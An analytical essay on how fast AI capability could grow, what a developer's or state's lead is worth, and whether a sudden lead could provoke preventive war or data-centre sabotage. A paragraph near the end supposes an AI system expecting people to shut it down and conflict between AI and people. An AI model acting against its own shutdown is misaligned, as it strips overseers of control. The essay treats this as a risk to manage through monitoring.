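New ideas need testing on expensive computer chips, which might well run short. If the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not sustain an acceleration. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a developer that needed a new training run for each round of ideas could not deploy a year's progress every five weeks. It might repeatedly improve an existing model instead, but nobody knows how far that can go. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic,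 whose companies sell the technology, though the paper mainly argues for more outside oversight of such companies.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can replace all of a developer's programmers to AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put a 30 percent chance on this taking less than one year and a 60 percent chance on less than three. The group's simulations of this takeoff ranged from one that took a few months to one that stalled until developers got more chips. In August 2026 the group lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff, because its model now accounts for the training that developers need to do before they benefit from better software.

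The same group has moved its starting point earlier. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. At 75 percent, full automation would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

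Most of the estimates describe a transition of months to a few years, much faster than any economic power transition in the historical data. All of them are far slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take minutes or days.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival. If AI capability doubles every seven months, the leader is about 1.8 times ahead. If it doubles every month, the same lead puts it 64 times ahead. A lead of *L* months is worth a factor of

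$$2^{L/D}$$

where *D* is the doubling time in months.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Faster AI progress can greatly change the balance between rivals even if the follower falls no further behind in time. In a simple example, two developers each double their capability every seven months until they can automate AI research, and every month after that. The leader reaches that point six months before its rival. Over those six months, the leader's capability grows from 1.8 times the follower's to 64 times, although its lead is still six months. If each side's chance of winning a conflict equalled its share of their combined capability,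 the follower's chance would fall from 36 percent to less than 2 percent.

Real power does not track AI capability so closely, and capability is not a single quantity that doubles on schedule. The advantage may also be short-lived. Suppose the developers hit a limit after ten monthly doublings. The follower reaches it six months after the leader, and the gap closes. The leader is more than eight times ahead for only about ten and a half months, so the lead matters mainly if the leader can use it in that time.

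### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers looked for historical examples. One suggested the first years of the American nuclear monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. Others pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and Incas, though epidemics and large numbers of local allies also helped them.

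Christiano wrote in the same discussion that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output.

AI companies are no longer as small as Christiano's imaginary team, which would have had $10 trillion after a 10,000-fold increase. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. That figure covers a whole industry rather than one developer, but it would need to grow only 35-fold to reach $10 trillion.

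The balance is harder to change between nuclear-armed rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence. A cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure might give a state subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would need something like a reliable way to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or a defence that could stop the missiles they fire.

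Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that no state could test such a strike under real conditions. The target could also add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, even a very large AI lead would not make it safe to invade a well-prepared nuclear power. Such a lead could still be decisive against the many states that have no nuclear weapons.

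### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
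| Chinese models behind American ones, overall index | From 2023 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, overall index | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer for cyber skills than on the general index, and cyber skills probably matter most directly in conflict between states.

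These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the leaders by four months but also by 8 points on its index. It also finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders have recently moved ahead in large steps, because a follower may match the model that led four months ago just after a much better one has appeared.

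yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example of this. In June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard tests, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of models, because comparing a new release with the nearest earlier one can overstate or understate the lag.

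The Stanford report measured a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global describes as near parity. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, particularly on tests where the best models already score near the maximum. The effect on the balance of power depends on how much more people can do with the stronger model, which test scores do not measure.

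All of these figures also compare released models, but developers use their newest systems internally first. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official date of 7 April. Adding six weeks to a seven-month lag makes little difference at the current pace, but with monthly doubling it would nearly triple the leader's advantage. The delay may be getting longer. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of their employees no longer thought the strongest could be released safely.

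The United States is trying to lengthen the lag. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

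A longer wait between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is no further behind the leaders when it comes out. Suppose a company's models arrive four months behind the leaders and it releases one every six months. Its best model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, the average rises to ten. The effect could be larger, since a company with fewer chips would probably also train weaker models, or smaller if it found other chips. The rule is too recent to show up in any measured gap.

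### Sudden jumps and who shares them

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

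At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's general index would have risen by about 9 points over those eight months, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Fairly steady overall improvement can therefore produce a leap on a single test, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. Military tasks may have thresholds too. A model that finds 90 percent of the steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an attacker who needs all of them.

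Both American companies crossed this threshold within the same eight months, and which one led depended on the test setup. It is therefore hard to say that either has a lead, let alone a decisive one.

New methods can also change the pace of progress for everyone. The gain of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived compares with 6 for models that do not reason this way. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. By their account, turning the copied method into a useful product took another year and a half.

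The most striking jump in AI capability so far became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the United States government before the announcement.

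Neither company gained much of a lead over the other. Each found the weaknesses on its own, presumably at around the same time, so neither could have kept them to itself for long. The United States, however, may have gained a large lead over other states. Its government learned about the weaknesses before other governments did, and such a government could in principle use them against rivals while repairing its own systems. Nothing public shows how soon a Chinese developer would have found them, or whether one already had. Measured lags of four to seven months suggest that the interval could be short, but a government could still read many messages in that time.

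### From a better model to a stronger state

When a company trains a better AI model, its state becomes more powerful only after a delay. The United States was similarly slow to use its economic lead over Britain in European politics. AI might spread faster because it is software, but the delay would vary a lot between uses.

Chan and colleagues point out that attack and defence in cyberspace can both move at the speed of AI. Biology is slower and favours attack, because a virus spreads by itself while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. New weapons need experiments, materials and factories, and even an AI much smarter than any engineer would have to wait for these. So an AI lead would probably affect cyber operations first and intelligence analysis soon after, and take longest to change the number of ships or missiles a state has. A lead of a few months might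 be too short to change those numbers.

A country's advantage depends on how many chips it has as well as how good its AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect access to AI chips to become a main source of national power, because a country could run more AI workers on more chips. A country with five times as many chips as its rival and a six-month lead in AI would have an overall advantage of about nine times if capability doubled every seven months, and 320 times if it doubled every month. The lead would contribute more than the chips only if capability doubled in less than about two and a half months.

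The AI Futures Project thinks 12 percent is a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI computing power. At the current pace, this shortage is probably a bigger handicap than the seven-month lag, which amounts to only about a factor of two if capability doubles every seven months. China has advantages elsewhere, and the Stanford report ranks it first in robots and research publications. Robots would matter a great deal if factory output limited power, but the same report found that AI-driven robots succeeded at only 12 percent of some real-world tasks, so nobody has much of this advantage yet.

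Armed forces also have to change to make use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list secure supply chains, reformed military organisations and human control over AI-assisted command among the problems that better technology alone cannot solve. A government must also be able to direct the companies that have the technology. The AI Futures Project had predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and give them priority for chips, but found no sign that this had happened. The government with the best AI companies might therefore get less from them than a government that controls weaker companies.

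A rival could erase a lead much faster by theft than by research. The numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, fit on ordinary storage devices, and a rival that copied them would have the leader's model at once. *AI 2027* assumed that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project now doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI meet that standard, mainly because they are not secure against their own AI agents, though the weights may be better protected.

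But a stolen model only matches the leader's capability at the time of the theft. If capability doubles every month, a thief that can't keep up with the research will be 64 times behind after six months. Theft therefore helps a follower most when progress is slow, and even then the follower needs chips to run the model.

### Will the gap widen or close?

The gap between rivals may widen if leaders can reinvest their advantage. A developer with better AI can do research faster, which extends its lead in both time and capability. If it also earns more, it can buy more chips. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace.

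Economic growth could widen the gap between countries more slowly but more permanently. Standard growth models predict very fast growth if AI can substitute for most human labour, and there is no reason to expect every country to reach that point at the same time. If one economy grew at 30 percent a year and its rival at 3 percent, the first would go from 80 percent of its rival's size to 125 percent in about two years. With a 5 percent gap in growth, the same shift would take nine years. If the first economy doubled every year and the second grew at 5 percent, it would take eight months.

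That is Organski's uneven industrialisation on a much shorter timescale. AI could also make a dominant state more dominant. If the United States automated first, no challenger would approach parity, and the states that fell behind, rather than the United States, would have reason to fear the future. That fear might or might not lead them to war.

The evidence so far fits rivals catching up better than a leader pulling away. American developers have stayed ahead since 2023, but Chinese developers have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch AI's index, even though the leaders began improving much faster after 2024. Methods such as step-by-step reasoning spread within months. Published research, open-weight models and staff who change jobs carry knowledge to rivals, and a follower can avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that this spread could help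 preserve the balance of power.

However, the leaders have not yet automated their research. The lag stayed around seven months while humans did most of the work, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did it, because the follower would have to automate too before it could move as fast. Leaders could also stop releasing their best models, which would deprive followers of examples to study and copy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but a change that small could easily come from the timing of a few releases.

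A better early sign would be a lag that grew for a year or more while AI did a rising share of the leaders' research. Outsiders would struggle to see this, because the companies control their internal models and automation figures and publish them selectively, so a rival government would have to guess how far behind its own developers were.

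## Would a sudden AI lead make war between states more likely?

If a government is unsure how far ahead a foreign AI developer is, it is also unsure how much time it has left to respond. Some researchers expect this to tempt governments into attacking rival AI projects. Others think nuclear weapons, doubts about the technology and the likely losses from a war would deter them.

### Why promises might stop working

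The argument that a sudden AI lead makes war more likely starts from the commitment problem. Suppose one country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could promise to leave its rival alone and to share the wealth that AI creates, and there might be plenty to share. But once it has the advantage, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. The rival may therefore decide to attack while its chances of winning are better than they will be later.

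States keep many promises because they will have to deal with each other again. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a model in which the United States and China meet only once. The model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both states would grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead.

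Repetition can change that. Suppose each state gets 3 a year when both cooperate and 1 when both sabotage, and a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 5 that year. The cheat gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later year, because its rival retaliates. If it values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, cheating leaves it worse off. But suppose that in any year one side's lead might become decisive, making retaliation impossible from then on. With these numbers, cooperation breaks down once the chance of that passes about 47 percent a year. The threshold would be lower if sabotage also improved a state's own chance of winning. So a takeoff could end this kind of cooperation if it were imminent, but would have little effect while it was still distant.

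Fast change also makes it harder for states to agree on who is stronger. A government that can read its rival's encrypted messages cannot prove it without prompting the rival to change its codes. If it keeps the ability secret, the rival underestimates its strength and may offer too little in negotiations, which is an example of Fearon's private-information problem.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race makes great-power conflict more likely, because a rival that puts survival first has strong reason to interfere. This argument works only against someone who accepts both assumptions. Someone who doubts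 that the advantage would be decisive has less reason to fear war, but also less reason to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act on this fear, mostly by means short of war. They argue that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because the state may either lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate them. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it finishes, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

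A rival would start with espionage to learn what to target. It might then covertly degrade a training run, by hacking or by having an insider tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of data centres, and then fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough.

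The threat works only if the project cannot protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

They do not think the arrangement would look after itself. Among their conditions for stability are:

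- each side knows in advance which actions count as which level of escalation
- states do not try to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences
- developers build large data centres far from cities
- inspections let rivals tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI
- chips stay out of the hands of governments and groups that deterrence would not restrain

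The logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is close to that of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of attack is enough to stop a weapons programme that others can see. But MAIM requires more of states than mutual assured destruction does. A nuclear power only has to refrain from launching its missiles, whereas a state under MAIM has to hold back research that its companies profit from, and its rival has to be able to tell which research that is. Damaging a data centre is also much less suicidal than launching a nuclear missile, which makes the threat easier to believe but also makes a government more likely to carry it out.

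### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are much less worried. They worked through three scenarios of preventive war and judged its probability low in absolute terms. RAND, the American research organisation, also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, sets out its four variables, which work roughly as follows:

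| Variable | What makes an attack more likely | What makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last | AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, so followers have time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | Progress depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and redundant |
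| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | A limited strike looks likely to escalate |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The rival seems sure to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

These are close to the four expectations that Levy listed in 1987, but they separate the effectiveness of an attack from its cost. In the first row, speed matters only in combination with size and durability. A sudden lead that followers copy within months would give a government little reason to risk a war.

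The fourth row is probably the main reason the overall probability is low. Most of Levy's examples of preventive motives, and nearly all of the attacks on nuclear programmes, involved states that had fought or expected to fight. The United States and China are rivals, but neither has much reason to think the other wants to destroy it. A government would have to expect something far worse than a richer and more overbearing rival to accept the risk of nuclear war.

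Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, than to prevent a rival's. A plausible reason is that a monopolist has better weapons and faces a weaker opponent. This fits Schub's finding that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one. But in the closest precedent, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

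A state may also prefer to let its rival win the race. Karl Mueller, who writes about preventive war at RAND, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might follow closely behind American developers, steal what it can, and expect to put the technology to better use. Sabotaging those developers would destroy what China hoped to copy. This strategy makes sense only if a follower can stay close, so it becomes less attractive if AI starts to improve AI and a lag of a few months becomes a huge gap in capability.

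### What nuclear weapons still prevent

In the same collection, Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker. For example, North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet the United States has not been able to force it to give up its weapons or to change much else in its foreign policy. Since such a large advantage has given the United States so little influence, Fearon argues, a lead in AI does not justify panic or a preventive attack.

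Fearon makes two exceptions. A state with a large AI lead might be able to seize territory that its opponent values less than survival, as in a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. AI might also make a nuclear first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. Fearon thinks the other side would take countermeasures and that a planned attack would remain unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

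The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how sure a threatened state would have to be that it would be disarmed before it chose war. Suppose it expects benefits of 50 a year as long as it can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and nothing if a rival's AI makes retaliation impossible. A nuclear war now would leave it with 10 a year on average. If its only choices were war and waiting, it would choose war only if it thought disarmament was more than 80 percent likely. Few governments could be that sure about a technology that nobody has built.

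Sabotage changes the calculation because it is so much cheaper. Suppose that an attack on the rival's data centres either stops the project or escalates into nuclear war. The threatened state then accepts quite a high risk of escalation even if disarmament is fairly unlikely:

| Chance of disarmament if it waits | Highest escalation risk it accepts if sabotage is sure to work | The same, if sabotage works half the time |
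|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent |
| 50 percent | 63 percent | 45 percent |

The figures are based on the assumptions that a state cares only about its expected benefits and that a successful attack stops the project for good. Most leaders would probably demand much better odds before risking a nuclear war. If an attack only delayed the project by a year, as strikes on nuclear programmes often have, the acceptable risk would be much lower. Even so, the calculation suggests that a deliberate war over an AI lead is unlikely, and that the larger danger is a limited attack that escalates.

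Fearon and Hendrycks may therefore disagree less about war than they seem to. If Fearon is right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, a well-informed government would put its chance of being disarmed near zero and leave its rival's data centres alone. But Mueller points out that decisions depend on what leaders believe. A government could still resort to sabotage because it feared a first strike that would have failed.

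### Objections to the sabotage proposal

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later work by one of the co-authors, developed the criticism. One objection is that AI progress has no obvious point at which a rival should attack, because systems improve a little with each release and no single event marks a threshold as a nuclear test does. A government that waits for unmistakable proof may wait too long. Governments also get unreliable intelligence about rival projects. The two sides would then be threatening war over conditions that neither could clearly define or reliably observe.

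Hendrycks and colleagues address part of this problem. They want states to agree on the steps of escalation in advance. They also think spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Inspections could supplement spying. AI systems might eventually check a data centre's code on site and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules, so the owner would not have to reveal its secrets to foreign inspectors.

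The answer about espionage is the weaker of the two because it depends on companies' security staying weak. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists and other rogue groups, and better protection would also make foreign spying harder. An agreed ladder of escalation would help both sides interpret an attack after it happens, but they would still have to decide what justifies the first step.

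Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which gives cover to covert sabotage. But sabotage that passes for an ordinary failure doesn't deter anyone, and a government can mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Suppose one training run in ten fails for ordinary reasons and rivals successfully sabotage one in twenty. When a run fails, the chance that sabotage caused it is about 34 percent, so a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong about two times in three.

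Mueller adds that defences usually discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but this works only if the attacker would lose a lot by failing. A government loses so little in a failed cyberattack that it may keep trying even if each attempt will probably fail.

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether data centres should be vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable to discourage a bid for dominance. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening them so that an attack would achieve little and be less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

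Dispersal protects a project only if the surviving sites can continue the work. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each site, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping a single-site project and a 35 percent chance of disabling all ten sites of a dispersed project. But if the dispersed project needs six of its ten sites to train a model, the attacker has to disable only five and is almost certain to succeed. Dispersal also takes years, and a rival that sees it happening may feel it has to attack first.

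Iran's case also counts against relying on threats alone. Anyone who expects MAIM to hold has to explain why governments would give up superintelligence under a threat that did not stop Iran from pursuing something much less valuable. One possible answer is that the United States and China could threaten step-by-step retaliation for years without a war, which Iran's rivals could not do.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes another reply, from 2025, in which Hendrycks and Khoja argued that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, so mutual restraint is no substitute for deterrence. Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of deliberately building trust.

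### What rivals can see, and what they believe

Rivals can see much of AI development, including large construction projects, chip purchases, electricity use and the test results companies publish. They have more trouble seeing new training methods or how much research AI already does inside a company. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses, other governments learned of a shift in power that may already have happened.

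As in the bargaining models, other states cannot act to prevent a power shift that stays hidden until it is complete. But a government that knows it would not detect such a shift in time may act on weak evidence or a forecast.

Forecasts may not persuade leaders. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. While leaders hold that doubt, they have no reason to attack a data centre to prevent it. But if an impressive demonstration changed their minds within a month, the leading state's project would be close to completion and they would have little time for diplomacy.

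Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's study that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, explaining the technology to them may make war more likely. RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides some evidence for this. It describes crisis exercises in which participants imagined that China might reach AGI first, and those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. However, participants did not face the consequences of their choices, and they might have been more careful in a real crisis. Keeping leaders ignorant would also fail in a crisis, because governments judge risk poorly when they are surprised.

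### Companies are not states

The commitment problem is much weaker between companies in one country than between governments. Unlike Organski's challengers, AI developers have no armies. If OpenAI overtook Google, neither would attack the other, because courts enforce their contracts and police protect their property. A company that fears falling behind can make an enforceable deal to sell itself, buy a stake in the leader or license the technology.

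A company's lead in AI becomes a problem when it becomes a state's lead. Patell and Guest give three reasons to expect rivals to treat the two as the same. First, the American government may buy the capability, as it did when the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, it may become more closely involved in the companies. Third, rivals may assume that it already is. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers often treated the company's abilities as a measure of American power. But Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory, which would make the AGI less threatening to them.

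Competition between companies also makes it harder to tell endogenous power shifts from exogenous ones. Beijing may see a sudden American advance as a decision that Washington made and could reverse, while Washington may see it as the result of several firms trying to beat each other. If Beijing then threatens to sabotage the project, it is threatening a government that did not start it. The companies have much less reason than a government to weigh the risk of war, so the threat works only if the government is willing and able to restrain them.

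Having several American developers close to each other in capability does not help Beijing. A foreign rival's position depends on its distance from the nearest American company, and sabotage is harder with several companies because stopping one leaves the others running.

The bargaining account also applies to conflict between AI systems and people, because it does not require either party to be a state. People may fear that an AI system will become too powerful to shut down, the system may expect them to shut it down first, and neither can easily commit to restraint. Some practices that limit wars between states might be missing. Two governments can agree to spare cities and civilians, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so the two sides have less to trade. The remedies are similar to those between states. People could monitor AI capabilities closely,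 limit how fast they increase, and build systems that interpret evidence roughly as people do, so that both sides form similar expectations about who would win.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff makes an AI lead much less frightening, because a lead of a few months is then worth too little to start a war over. Governments also have time to copy the leader, negotiate and compensate each other. But the contest lasts longer, which leaves more time for a war to break out. By this exposure argument, a one-year takeoff is as dangerous as a ten-year one only if its yearly risk of war is about ten times as high.

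The balance of power after a fast takeoff matters as much as the takeoff itself. If several states remain roughly equal, they still face a risk of war over the other nine years. If one state is left dominant, war may become very unlikely because no other state could resist, although the others might be unhappy with the peace.

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, makes a version of the exposure argument in her chapter. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions. A fast race that everyone can observe might therefore be safer than a slow one that they can't. She also hopes AGI would help leaders in a crisis by predicting how rivals will interpret a move.

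Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed is the danger, because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up talks, while the strategic situation with AI could change within weeks or months. He also expects automated weapons to react to each other faster than people can follow, which could start what he calls a flash war.

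Kreps's argument depends heavily on her assumption that governments can see rivals' test results and computing power. If they can't, a fast race would give them less time to learn about their rivals without giving them more information. She also expected AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so she was comparing a fast race with decades of ambiguity. If full automation of AI research is only a few years off, as several forecasts suggest, speeding up would shorten the period of ambiguity only a little.

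The danger of an AI takeoff probably depends on whether it lasts long enough for states to negotiate or to prepare an attack. Ten years is enough time for both, but a takeoff of a few days is too short for either, so any attack would have to come before it starts, based on a forecast. The most dangerous length may be six months to two years. A government could notice the takeoff and prepare cyberattacks and missile strikes, but still have too little time to agree on inspections, which took years to negotiate for nuclear weapons. Most current estimates of takeoff speed include that range.

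Slow takeoffs may also create windows of opportunity. If AI transforms cyberattacks one year, submarine detection three years later and missile defence after that, each step could give one side a temporary advantage and a reason to use it. Each window would be smaller than the single one in a fast takeoff, but there would be more of them.

### Slowing, showing or sharing the shift

Patell and Guest propose that the United States show in advance that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They admit this is hard if a rival is certain the advantage is coming, because signals that are costly today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and the next president may not feel bound by the current one's promise. Public promises usually bind leaders because breaking them is embarrassing, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking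 a promise to a foreign adversary.

Real rivals would be uncertain, so reassurance could help a lot without fully convincing them. A rival would be threatened only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets it, and the United States uses it against the rival. If the rival thinks each of these is 50 percent likely given the ones before, the combined chance is 12.5 percent. If reassurance cut the last of the three probabilities to 20 percent, the combined chance would fall to 5 percent. In the sabotage calculation above, with an attack that is sure to work, the escalation risk that the rival accepts would then drop from about 16 percent to 6 percent.

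The proposed measures range from ordinary to speculative. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour, limit who may use the most powerful systems, or change who has the authority to start a war. Some future technology might also make an attack on rivals nearly impossible, an arrangement called a foreclosure guarantee. Such a guarantee would come closest to solving the commitment problem, because it would remove the ability to attack and would not depend on goodwill.

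Notification and verification address uncertainty more than commitment. Brundage suggests that developers warn each other's governments before major releases or large gains in capability. He also suggests accounting for computing power, so that inspectors know what all but a small share of advanced chips are doing. This is feasible partly because few companies make such chips. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work, because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspectors would see too many secrets. They want leading states and companies to agree on markers that distinguish military systems.

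Early notice of a big AI advance would give a rival time to negotiate, but also time to attack. Early notice probably helps most when the advance is modest and the rival would otherwise imagine something worse.

Sharing the benefits of AI is the most obvious bargain, but also the easiest to undo, because a leader that sends money or gives access to its models can stop whenever it likes. Handing over a source of power, such as chips, is harder to reverse and closer to the bargains over arms that Chadefaux described. But transferring chips would reassure a rival less in a fast takeoff. In the earlier example, a country has five times its rival's chips and a six-month lead. If capability doubles every seven months, cutting the chip ratio to two to one would reduce the country's overall advantage from about 9 times to 3.6. If capability doubles every month, the advantage would still be 128 times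 after the same cut. Reassuring a rival in a fast takeoff would mean sharing the models or the research itself.

The other option is to slow AI research down. The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined a proposal to give governments the option to "pace" automated AI research. It thought some preparation was justified, but called the term "pace" vague and warned against deciding lightly to slow progress. Hendrycks and colleagues are more dismissive of a voluntary pause, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If the leader alone slowed down and its rival could see it, the rival would be reassured without any inspection, but the leader would give up the lead both sides were racing for.

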